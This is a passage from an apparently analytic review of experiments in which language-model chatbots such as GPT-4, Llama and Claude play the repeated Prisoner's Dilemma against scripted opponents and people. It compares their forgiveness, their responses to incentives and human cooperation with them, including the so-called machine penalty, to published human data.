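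Llama 2's play in the second half of that match looks extraordinarily forgiving, but the researchers suggest it came from a bias towards cooperation combined with trouble using long prompts. In the ten-round version, Llama 2 did not forgive the same opponent at all, which supports their explanation. The length of the history did not change how Llama 3 or GPT-3.5 behaved, and GPT-3.5 settled at about 20% cooperation.

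The researchers used the ten-round window for the rest of the experiment, which makes grudges harder to measure. In the example prompt printed in the paper, even the running totals cover only the rounds shown, so the prompt seems to contain no trace of a defection more than ten rounds old. Against an opponent that cooperates 90% of the time, about a third of all ten-round windows contain no defection. A model that appeared to forgive in those rounds might have cooperated because its prompt no longer showed a defection.

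### The comparison with people

Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do and that Llama 3 was closer to the human level. They tested no people themselves and took the human results from published work, mainly a 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette and a 2018 paper by Romero and Rosokha. In those experiments, people played indefinitely repeated games with other people, who noticed defections and could punish them.

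The random opponents never retaliated against defection. If such an opponent cooperates with probability α, a player earns an average of 3α points per round by cooperating and 1 + 4α by defecting. Defecting earns more at every α, and the difference grows as the opponent becomes more cooperative. At α = 0.9, always cooperating earns about 270 points over the match and always defecting about 460. The models' instructions were to get as many points as possible in the long run. By that standard, Llama 3 played best, and the more cooperative models missed points they could have earned by defecting.

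But a player isn't told that the opponent will never react, and can only find out by defecting and watching what happens. People might explore this way and learn to exploit a random opponent, or they might cooperate as Llama 2 did. We can't tell which from experiments in which people play each other.

The comparison between chatbots and people is weakest for hostile opponents. The paper contrasts the models' grim trigger with people's tendency to always defect when conditions discourage cooperation. In the human experiments, those conditions were low rewards or a small chance of meeting again, but for the models they were an opponent that defected often. Grim trigger and always defect also differ by fewer than two rounds in 100 on average against an opponent that cooperates 40% of the time, so this part of the gap mostly repeats the difference in first moves.

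The games with fairly cooperative opponents provide better evidence. In those games, the strategy "always cooperate" fitted Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 best, and it is easy to distinguish from tit-for-tat and grim trigger when a random opponent defects in a fifth of the rounds. Few people use this strategy in the published estimates, so these two models probably forgave more than most people would, as long as the opponent cooperated most of the time.

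### GPT-4 after a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion about GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The first version of the paper dates from May 2023, so the research began with early models.

Five models played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma games against each other: GPT-4, two older OpenAI models (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003), Anthropic's Claude 2 and Llama 2. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 8, P = 5 and S = 0. The prompt called the two moves F and J, to avoid words such as "cooperate", and each model answered with a single letter. The researchers set the temperature to 0.

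The models also played against three simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and one that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated with the third program in round one but never again, which is how the grim trigger strategy would play.

Because the temperature was 0, repeating the same match would give nearly the same moves every time, so Akata and colleagues tested many versions of the prompt. They changed the order and names of the options, and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In all but two of these combinations, both with coins, GPT-4 and the program cooperated with each other in at most 10% of rounds. Adding cover stories, stating an explicit goal or lengthening the game did not make GPT-4 forgiving either.

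GPT-4 might have failed to notice that the program had gone back to cooperating. To check, the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds.

That was the most profitable reply. The program, like the random opponents, never punished anyone:

| GPT-4's play | GPT-4's points | Program's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
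| Cooperates once, then always defects | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Tit-for-tat | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Always defects | 95 | 5 | 100 |

A player scores the most points against this program by continuing to defect, because the program doesn't react. Akata and colleagues note that even against a partner who does react, defecting throughout is the equilibrium when both players know that the game has ten rounds. They also found that GPT-4 scored best of the five models across the family of games related to the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning 87% of its highest possible score, compared with 73% for Llama 2. They attribute GPT-4's success to selfish and unforgiving play.

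GPT-4 began cooperating again after the defection once Akata and colleagues told it in the prompt that the other player could make mistakes. Earlier research by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had found that people also forgive more readily when they know that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The researchers then paired GPT-4 with 195 people recruited online. Each person played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and ten of a coordination game, without knowing whether the other player was a person or a machine. Some faced the ordinary GPT-4. Others faced a version prompted to predict the person's next move before choosing its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prediction step made mutual cooperation somewhat more common (P = 0.01) but left people's average scores about the same (P = 0.64). People were also more likely to believe this version was human.

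Everyone in that experiment played only against GPT-4, so the results can't show whether GPT-4 forgave less than a human partner would have.

### Why the two GPT-4 results disagree

GPT-4 usually cooperated again after two defections in the game used by Mei and colleagues, but it did not do so after one defection in the game used by Akata and colleagues. The payoffs can't easily explain this difference, because mutual cooperation offered a smaller gain over mutual defection in the first game. As a share of the mutual cooperation payoff, (R − P)/R, the gain was 0.25 in the first game and 0.375 in the second.

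Temperature is not a convincing explanation either. Mei and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which allows less likely answers. But GPT-4 cooperated in round 3 in 25 of their 30 sessions, so cooperation was already the most likely answer, and a lower temperature should have made it more common.

The remaining possible explanations for the difference between the two studies are the prompt, the form of the answer and the version of the model. Mei and colleagues called the moves "push" and "pull" and set no limit on the length of the answer, while Akata and colleagues allowed only a single letter. A model that can write a few sentences before choosing may be more likely to cooperate again after a defection. Neither paper tests this by changing only the form of the answer.

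*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023) adds some support for the finding that chatbots are unforgiving. Two GPT players played a repeated game, each prompted to be either selfish or concerned with fairness. Two fair players cooperated nearly 100% of the time, but cooperation fell below 20% when a fair player met a selfish one. After a round in which both had defected, neither kind of player was likely to cooperate again. Here the partner reacted to the model's moves, so failing to resume cooperation lowered both players' payoffs.

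### Tournaments between models

In a tournament, models play many kinds of partner that react to their moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and up to ten textbook strategies. The payoffs were again 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the prompt, they told the models to maximise their total score and gave the probability that the match would end after each round.

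A tournament had five phases. In each, every player met every other, and strategies with above-average scores got more copies in the next phase. The models gave almost 32,000 explanations, one before each choice.

| Tournament | Chance of ending each round | Google model cooperates | OpenAI model cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 63% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 25% | 47% | 80% |
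| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |
| Same models, with a random player added in each phase | 10% | 84% | 87% |
| Same models, with Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 93% | 96% |

Claude 3 Haiku also cooperated 96% of the time in the last tournament. These rates depend partly on who else was playing, because even a strict tit-for-tat player cooperates often with cooperative partners. To see how the models reacted, Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated how often each one cooperated after each of the four outcomes of the previous round: mutual cooperation, being exploited, exploiting the partner and mutual defection.

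On these measures, the OpenAI models were more forgiving than the Gemini models, which were more likely to retaliate and to exploit a cooperative partner. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving. It often cooperated again after a partner had exploited it, and after it had exploited a partner.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes defected first. When matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated in only 70% of its moves against grim trigger and 79% against win-stay lose-shift. Neither strategy defects first, so Gemini must have done so in every match with them where cooperation broke down. Defecting against grim trigger lost Gemini a lot of points, because that strategy never cooperates again after one defection.

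One published explanation shows a model misreading retaliation. In round four of a match against generous tit-for-tat, a version of tit-for-tat that leaves one defection in ten unpunished, a Gemini model defected. It explained that the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once, and seemed likely to defect again. But generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection, so the opponent's two defections must have been responses to Gemini's own defections in the first two rounds.

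The most dramatic result came from the tournament in which each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. GPT-4o mini disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as evidence that Gemini adapts and OpenAI's models do not. But it is weak evidence about forgiveness, because three in four matches ended after a single round, so the cooperation rates of 2% and 96% mostly reflect opening moves.

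More forgiving models did not necessarily do worse. The last tournament began with four copies each of the three models, a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy, and a player that moved at random. Claude 3 Haiku finished with five copies, and GPT-4o mini, which was less forgiving, finished with three. But each tournament ran only once, so a difference of one or two copies could easily be luck.

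### More forgiving than people, or less?

Among these experiments, only the MobLab data let us compare how people and a chatbot react to a defection in the same game. The students in that data were more lenient than GPT-4 in round two. Some who had cooperated in round one kept cooperating after the other player defected, which GPT-4 did not do in any session. For later rounds, chatbots can only be compared with people in other experiments, where many play tit-for-tat, many play grim trigger or always defect, and few let defections go unpunished.

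By that standard, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were probably more forgiving than most people towards a partner who cooperated most of the time, but not towards a hostile one. Llama 3 was less forgiving than the many people who play tit-for-tat. GPT-4 could be more or less forgiving than people depending on the prompt, so it makes little sense to give it a single ranking.

GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku tend to be more forgiving than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but this compares the three models only with each other. All three are small, inexpensive models that their makers have since replaced. Anwar and Georgalos tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, against people instead of scripted opponents.

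## Do chatbots respond to the incentives that change human choices?

Most of the chatbots that researchers tested between 2023 and 2025 responded weakly, or not at all, to incentives that strongly affect how often people cooperate. With one set of payoffs, GPT-3.5 cooperated 81% of the time whether the chance of another round was 95% or 50%. People playing for the same payoffs cooperated 83% of the time when the chance was 95% but only 21% when it was 50%, so a test of the 95% game alone would have missed the difference.

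### The chance of another round and the reward for cooperating

These figures come from *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which covers twelve versions of the indefinitely repeated game. The versions combined a reward R of 32, 40 or 48 points with a continuation probability δ of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. T, P and S stayed at 50, 25 and 12 points, as in the 2011 experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette. The human data came from earlier experiments and from new sessions with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, which filled the four gaps in the earlier data.

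To test the chatbot, the researchers paired two copies of a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 in 250 conversations per version. The prompt told each copy to maximise its own total payoff and described the other player as an AI with the same instructions. Each copy had to answer control questions correctly before it chose, and the researchers repeated the goal and the continuation probability in every round. They stopped every conversation after ten rounds because longer ones might not have fitted into the model's memory, but the prompt didn't mention this limit.

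The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds.

| δ | People, R = 32 | GPT-3.5, R = 32 | People, R = 40 | GPT-3.5, R = 40 | People, R = 48 | GPT-3.5, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 76% | 21% | 81% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 76% | 60% | 80% | 68% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 36% | 79% | 80% | 81% | 89% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 57% | 75% | 83% | 81% | 88% | 81% |

Across versions of the game, GPT-3.5's cooperation rate varied by 7 percentage points, compared with 81 for people. The *Online Appendix for Algorithmic Cooperation* (2023) reports regressions in which raising δ from 0.5 to 0.95 increased GPT-3.5's rate by about 2 points and raising R from 32 to 48 increased it by less than 3. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more often the further δ was above the risk-dominance threshold, but this effect amounts to only about 5 points between the least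 and most favourable versions.

GPT-3.5's strategies changed little with the incentives either. Kasberger and colleagues estimated that always defecting accounted for between 4% and 8% of its play in all twelve versions of the game. Among the students in the 2011 experiment, that strategy's share fell from 92% under the conditions least favourable to cooperation to zero under the most favourable.

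However, the human rates come mostly from people who had already played several supergames, while GPT-3.5 had played none. In the new sessions in Germany, people cooperated in 66% to 75% of choices in their first supergame, depending on which of the four versions they played, and in 88% to 99% in their last. GPT-3.5's rate in the same versions was 81% to 82%, between the rates for beginners and experienced players.

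Beginners also respond less to incentives. In their first supergame, the students in the 2011 experiment cooperated more often when the reward was higher, but not when the continuation probability (δ) was higher. GPT-3.5's first-round cooperation rate was between 88% and 93% in all six versions of the game that those students played. It responded to neither incentive, at least over that range of δ, so it resembled inexperienced people in its response to the continuation probability but not to the reward.

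Kasberger and colleagues also tested a much simpler kind of program, a Q-learning algorithm, which knows no language at all. It keeps a table of numbers, Q(s, a), each of which estimates the long-run value of making move a in situation s (for example, after both players have cooperated). After every round it updates the number for the move it has just made:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + δ × highest Q in the new situation)

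Here α sets how fast the program learns. Programs that could remember one round ended up cooperating between 0% and 66% of the time across the twelve versions, and usually more often when δ or R was higher. In this respect they resembled experienced people much more than GPT-3.5 did. A Q-learning program uses the payoffs and δ to calculate its moves, and it practises for an enormous number of rounds. GPT-3.5 is given the payoffs and δ in written instructions, and they may not affect its answer.

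### Later models

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models newer than GPT-3.5 in an adaptation of Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, which compared matches that ended at random with matches of known length. The payoffs were T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. In the "dice" games, a die roll after each round decided whether the match continued. In the fixed games, the prompt gave the number of rounds, which matched the expected length of the dice games. The prompt also described the model as an undergraduate at the University of California, Los Angeles, who would receive money for points.

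| Rounds (expected or fixed) | People, dice | People, fixed | Six models, dice | Six models, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (δ = 0) | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 (δ = 0.5) | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 (δ = 0.75) | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

When the chance of another round (δ) was 0.75, the six models cooperated 37.8% of the time on average, and people 37.6%. But people's cooperation had risen from 9% when there was no chance of another round, while the models' had risen only from 33%. The models' average did not rise between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, although with these payoffs cooperation can be an equilibrium only when δ is at least 0.54.

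The averages also conceal large differences between models:

| Model | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% | 22% | 38% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 3% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
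| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

In the dice games, each of the two Claude models cooperated at nearly the same rate, within four points, at every value of δ. So did DeepSeek-R1, which hardly ever cooperated. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more at δ = 0.5 than at δ = 0, as people did, but then less at δ = 0.75 than at δ = 0.5.

Some of this may be due to the partners. Each model supplied four of the 24 players in a session, and all of them played one another, so a model that retaliates would defect more in longer matches because o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were among its opponents. This could explain the drop for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 99% is more striking given these opponents, because it must have kept cooperating with partners that defected.

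Other experiments with repeated games gave mixed results. Anwar and Georgalos note that GPT-4 did not respond to the probability that the game would continue in the research by Akata and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded most clearly, in tournaments that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran. Its cooperation rate fell from 85% when a match had a 10% chance of ending after each round to 2% when the chance was 75%, a drop too large to attribute to luck. Cooperation could not be an equilibrium at 75%, so Gemini stopped cooperating roughly where theory says self-interested players should. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in the same tournaments.

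Palatsi and colleagues also report a more favourable result than most, with some models reproducing human cooperation across many games. If human cooperation rates differ between those games, this is stronger evidence than a match in one game, because a model that always cooperates at the same rate could not match them all. The result also fits the differences between models in the table above, so whether chatbots respond to incentives may depend mostly on which chatbot one tests.

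### A known last round

People cooperate less when they know which round is the last. In Dal Bó's experiment, they cooperated 17 percentage points less in games of exactly two rounds than in dice games of the same expected length, and 16 points less in games of exactly four rounds. The six models' differences were 17 and 14 points, so on average they seem to have responded to a known end almost exactly as people did.

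The one-round games cast doubt on this. A dice game with δ = 0 always ends after one round, so its incentives are identical to those of a game with a fixed length of one round. People cooperated 9% of the time in one and 10% in the other. The models cooperated 33% of the time in the dice version and 16% in the fixed version. This is another 17-point difference, and the chance of future rounds can't explain it because neither game has any.

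The wording of the dice games probably accounts for most of the difference in the longer games as well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to language about future rounds rather than to the actual chance of playing them. Nearly all of the effect came from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all of its one-round dice games but only 38% of its one-round fixed games. The one-round percentages fit 32 choices per model, so these would be 32 out of 32 and 12 out of 32, a much larger difference than chance would be likely to produce. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated slightly less in the dice games than in the fixed ones at every length.

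In games with a fixed number of rounds, GPT-4o responded to the game's length much as people did. Its cooperation rate rose from 22% with one round to 47% with four, while the human rate rose from 10% to 21%. DeepSeek-R1 and o1 nearly always defected in these games, which is consistent with backward induction. But they also nearly always defected when the end was random and backward induction doesn't apply, so they don't seem to have been reacting to knowing which round was last.

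These averages don't show what the models did in the last round, where human cooperation usually drops close to zero. GPT-4o's cooperation may have dropped too. If it cooperated as rarely in the last of four rounds as it did in one-round games, it must have cooperated about 55% of the time in the first three to average 47%. But a constant rate of 47% would give the same average.

In the five-round matches that Mei and colleagues ran, GPT-4 usually cooperated in the last round, as often as in round three. Few people would do that. However, the scripted partner had just gone back to cooperating, which may have offset a tendency to defect in the last round.

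### The same partner or a new one

Repetition matters to people largely because they will meet the same person again. Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022) had people play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, either with one fixed partner or with partners who changed. The payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperating lowered a player's own score by one point and raised the partner's by three, whatever the partner did. A player with a fixed partner can hope to get that point back in later rounds, but when partners change, the benefit goes to a stranger. People with fixed partners cooperated 56.1% of the time and earned an average of 212 points over the 100 rounds. Those with changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time and earned an average of 157.

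Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, gave the same payoffs to five small open models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. None of them showed a drop close to the 28 points seen in people:

- Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner.
- Gemma 7B had the largest drop, from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones.
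- Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions.
- Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more often when partners changed.
- Phi Mini MoE did too, going from 28% to 50%.

This evidence is limited because the experiment had only one run of 100 rounds for each model and condition. In a repeated game, one early defection can affect every later round, so Phi's 22-point rise might not reappear in a second run. Gao and Raffo report no statistical tests because their data did not meet the assumptions of the tests they considered.

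The prompt also listed every earlier round when the partner was fixed, but left out the history of play with particular opponents when partners changed. In the changing-partner condition, the model's opponent also had no memory. A model whose earlier opponents had defected therefore had less information to react to. People who change partners still remember how earlier strangers behaved.

The prompt also described the model as "a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies", but asked it to choose only to maximise its total points. The model's responses may reflect its idea of how a fallible person would play rather than how it would play without an assigned role.

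The labels are perhaps the most serious problem. The model had to answer B, for blue, to cooperate and Y, for yellow, to defect, and the prompt always listed B first. A model that tends to pick the first option, or the letter B, would therefore look extremely cooperative. Swapping the labels would distinguish this bias from a tendency to cooperate, but Gao and Raffo report no such test. Qwen answered B every time, which fits either explanation.

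These models failed to reproduce a large human effect under this prompt. We can't tell from this experiment whether they would have ignored a change of partner if the prompt had given them the same information as the human players and the labels had varied.

### The size of the stakes

Multiplying all four payoffs by the same number doesn't change the structure of the game, so a player who only compares expected points should choose the same move for 400 yen as for 100. It is less clear how people respond to this change than to the other incentives. Some evidence comes from television game shows in which two contestants decide whether to share a prize or try to take all of it. List (2006) found that the size of the prize had no important effect on cooperation in the American show *Friend or Foe?*, while two studies of the British show *Golden Balls* found less cooperation when more money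 was at stake. These games differ slightly from the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a contestant whose partner tries to take everything gets nothing whichever move they choose.

Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) had 162 Japanese university students each play 30 one-shot games in a laboratory, for stakes of 100, 200 or 400 yen. Students could keep their money or send it to the other player, who would receive double. They were less likely to cooperate when the stakes were higher.

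*Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. In about 400 sessions per model, the researchers asked each model to imagine being a Japanese college student and to play three games in a row, one at each stake, answering with a single letter.

| Stake | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen | 53% | 8% | 57% |
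| 200 yen | 60% | 9% | 60% |
| 400 yen | 64% | 7% | 65% |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated more as the stakes rose, while the students cooperated less. GPT-4 did not respond to the stakes. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini, the difference in cooperation between 100 and 400 yen is statistically significant.

Even so, the increase may have little to do with money. Every model cooperated most in the first game of a session and least in the third, whichever stake came first. Across the four orders the researchers used, 100 yen came first or third but never second, while 200 and 400 yen each came first once, second twice and third once. The fairest comparison is therefore between 200 and 400 yen, where cooperation rose by only about 4 points for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which is small enough to be chance. GPT-3.5's increase also disappeared when the researchers slightly reworded the instructions. It then cooperated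 49% of the time for 100 yen and 47% for 400.

The students played for real money and the chatbots did not, so a model could only have imitated how people feel about larger sums. None of these three models did, and where a question came in the conversation affected them more than how much money the question involved.

GPT-4's low cooperation rate is harder to explain than its lack of response to the stakes. It cooperated about 8% of the time in the Japanese game, and never with the reworded instructions, but it cooperated in 92% of first moves in the experiment by Mei and colleagues. Based on the payoffs, it should have cooperated more in the Japanese game, where the relative gain from mutual cooperation was twice as large. But the Japanese game lasted one round instead of five, and its prompt was very different.

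## What happens when people and chatbots play each other?

When people could talk to a recent chatbot before playing, they cooperated with it at least as often as with another person. Without chat, they cooperated in only about half of the rounds, although the chatbot nearly always started by cooperating. Several other experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with people, a pattern known as the machine penalty. Chat may explain why the penalty did not appear here, but no experiment has tested this directly.

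### The experiment with GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven supergames each, 30 rounds in all, with a continuation probability of 0.8. Three groups played against GPT-5.2 and knew it. The first could not chat, the second could exchange messages with the chatbot for three minutes before each supergame, and the third could do so for two minutes before every round. In the fourth group, people played each other, also with chat before every round.

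The table shows how often people cooperated. It leaves out the chatbot's own moves.

| | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 49% | 84% | 85% | 76% |
| First round of a supergame | 58% | 92% | 89% | 83% |
| Later rounds | 46% | 82% | 83% | 74% |
| Last three supergames | 55% | 84% | 83% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing. With chat before every round, people cooperated 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with each other, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the last three supergames, the difference was 3 points. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in a different laboratory from the other two groups, so some of these differences may come from who took part.

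In a March 2026 version of the paper, Anwar and Georgalos concluded nearly the opposite, that people did not learn to trust the chatbot as they learned to trust each other. That version covered only the two groups that chatted with the chatbot, and compared them with pairs of people from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same payoffs. Those pairs cooperated 94% to 99% of the time in the last three supergames, compared with about 82% for people playing GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos later ran their own pairs of people, who cooperated only 80% of the time, about as often as the people playing GPT-5.2.

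The two human benchmarks come from different games. In Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, one move in ten counted as the opposite of what the player had chosen. That should make cooperation harder, so it can't explain why their pairs cooperated more. Whatever the reason, switching the human comparison group reversed the finding.

### How GPT-5.2 played

GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine out of ten supergames in every group, and it was rarely the first to defect. Tit-for-tat fitted its moves best. When it punished a defection, it kept punishing for longer than people did.

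The paper describes GPT-5.2's system prompt as fixed but does not print the wording, so we don't know what the researchers told it to do. Its behaviour could have come from an instruction to be cooperative or from one to earn as many points as possible. Against either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, steady cooperation earns an expected 150 points per supergame and always defecting earns 105. Defecting only in the first round against tit-for-tat earns an expected 133 (37, then 0, then 30 a round if the match continues). A selfish player who expects to meet tit-for-tat should therefore cooperate from the start and keep cooperating. So we can't learn much from GPT-5.2's opening moves about whether it would be generous if that meant earning fewer points. The chats can't be the source of its cooperation, because it opened the same way without them.

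The same calculation applies to the person playing against the chatbot. Defecting once against GPT-5.2 lowered a person's score by about 17 points on average if the chatbot answered with tit-for-tat, and always defecting lowered it by 45. In the group without chat, people still opened with defection in 42% of supergames. They may not have expected the chatbot to cooperate, or they may have expected it not to retaliate.

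In the chats, GPT-5.2 left little doubt about either. Before play, its side of the conversation included a promise to cooperate in 98% of cases and a threat to punish defection in 96%. Half the time it spelled out tit-for-tat. People threatened the chatbot in 11% of these conversations, and they never threatened each other. (A program using fixed word patterns sorted the messages. On a test sample, it agreed with the final human labels for the stated strategy 87% of the time.)

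Play mostly followed these announcements. When a player announced tit-for-tat before a supergame, its moves matched that strategy in every round 90% of the time. The player making this announcement was nearly always GPT-5.2. In the group that chatted before every round, however, only half of the threats led to punishment when the partner had just defected. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that players keep promises more reliably than threats. About 544 of the 558 threats in that group came from GPT-5.2, so the result is mainly about the chatbot. Some of the threats that didn't lead to punishment may not have been empty. A message that offers to cooperate again but warns against another defection would count as a threat, and cooperating afterwards would be consistent with it.

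### How people adapted to the chatbot

When they could chat before every round, people seemed to play differently depending on whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. Strategy frequency estimates showed that 40% of people who played each other used tit-for-tat. Among those who played GPT-5.2, the most common strategy was always cooperate, also at 40%. On the face of it, people were willing to punish another person for defecting, but not the chatbot.

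The estimates can't really support that claim. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and always cooperate differ only in what they prescribe after a defection. They all fit matches of unbroken cooperation equally well, so a thousand such matches would be no better than one for telling them apart.

Most of GPT-5.2's defections were replies to a defection, so a person who never defected would seldom have faced one. We can therefore tell strategies apart mostly among people who defected first. Human partners were less predictable and opened with defection in 17% of supergames, so more people had a defection to respond to. The same person could therefore look like a tit-for-tat player against people and an unconditional cooperator against GPT-5.2 without changing strategy.

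The estimated shares in the March version are unstable. Among people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the share of always cooperate was 40% over all seven supergames but only 12% in the last three. In the group with one chat, GPT-5.2's own share of grim trigger fell from 43% over all supergames to 10% in the last three, while its share of tit-for-tat rose from 47% to 75%. The software reset GPT-5.2 before every supergame, so it can't have learned over the session. The change in its estimated strategies must have come from how people played against it, or from chance.

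People's messages don't settle the question. In the groups that chatted before every round, only about 3% of people's contributions stated a rule for the match, whoever the partner was. People asked GPT-5.2 about its strategy in 30% of conversations, compared with 17% when they talked to each other. They also discussed the payoffs more with GPT-5.2.

### The machine penalty

In experiments without chat, people have often treated machines worse than they treat other people. *Algorithm exploitation* (Deroy, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people played either a person or an AI agent in several games. People expected the machines to be as cooperative as other people but cooperated less with them. According to *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, a press release from LMU Munich, nearly 2,000 people took part. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they were as willing to take a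 risk on the AI as on a person, but betrayed it much more often to earn more money.

A player who defects because she expects her partner to cooperate is exploiting the partner, which is a different problem from distrust. A distrustful player defects to protect herself from a partner she expects to defect, so evidence that the partner is cooperative should change her mind. The same evidence would only encourage an exploitative player.

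Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, measured this by asking players what they expected their partner to do. In 2022, they had 346 students play one-shot and finitely repeated games with either a person or an artificial agent. The agent was a simple program that imitated human cooperation rates and played on behalf of a human. In the one-shot games, the kind of partner made no difference. In the repeated games, people cooperated less with the program, and those who expected cooperation were more likely to exploit the program than to exploit a person.

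People may therefore react to the label "machine" itself. In Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, 1,847 people recruited online played ten indefinitely repeated supergames against one of three kinds of opponent, and knew which kind they had:

- another person;
- an "imitator", which copied what a randomly chosen human player had done in similar situations;
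- an "optimiser", which had learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible against the imitator.

The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, so cooperation could be an equilibrium from a continuation probability of 0.375 and was risk dominant from 0.583. The researchers used probabilities of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85. At all three, people cooperated most with other people, less with the imitator and least with the optimiser. The researchers designed the imitator to play as people do, so the lower cooperation with it than with other people is good evidence that people cooperate less with a partner because it is a machine.

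The second gap is more surprising because the optimiser had learned to open exactly as the risk-dominance threshold predicts, so at 0.85 it opened with cooperation. People still cooperated less with it than with the erratic imitator. Knowing that the program was maximising its own profit may have mattered more to them than its opening move, although the program may also have played less cooperatively later in the match.

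The penalty does not appear in every country. In the United States, people cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, and felt bad about exploiting humans but not agents. In Japan, people cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. People's beliefs about whether their partner is a bot also affect cooperation, apart from how the partner plays. When experimenters gave people true or false information about this in a repeated game, bots drew more cooperation than humans did, but lost this advantage if people knew they were bots.

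### GPT-4 against students in Cologne

In August 2023, 304 students in Cologne each played ten rounds online with GPT-4. The students knew the number of rounds and could not chat. GPT-4 moved first in every round, and the student responded.

With neutral instructions, 41% of the students defected in the first round. GPT-4 usually opened by cooperating, so many of them probably defected after seeing it cooperate. Doubt about GPT-4's move can't explain those defections. GPT-4 retaliated, and the students who defected in the first round averaged 102 points, compared with 169 for those who cooperated.

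Sessions with two copies of GPT-4 produced more cooperation than sessions with a student and GPT-4. This comparison does not show whether students cooperate less with a chatbot than with another student, because no students played each other. In the first round, 59% of the students cooperated, almost the same as the 58% of people's first moves that were cooperative against GPT-5.2 without chat. In both experiments, people defected on about four in ten first moves, even though their partner would very likely have cooperated and would retaliate if they defected.

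### Chat, repetition or the kind of machine?

These experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | Machine | Chat | Game | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Imitates human rates | No | One-shot | No difference |
| Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues | Imitates human rates | No | Finitely repeated | Lower |
| Blonski and colleagues | Imitator | No | Indefinitely repeated | Lower |
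| Blonski and colleagues | Optimiser | No | Indefinitely repeated | Lowest |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | Every round | Indefinitely repeated | No lower |

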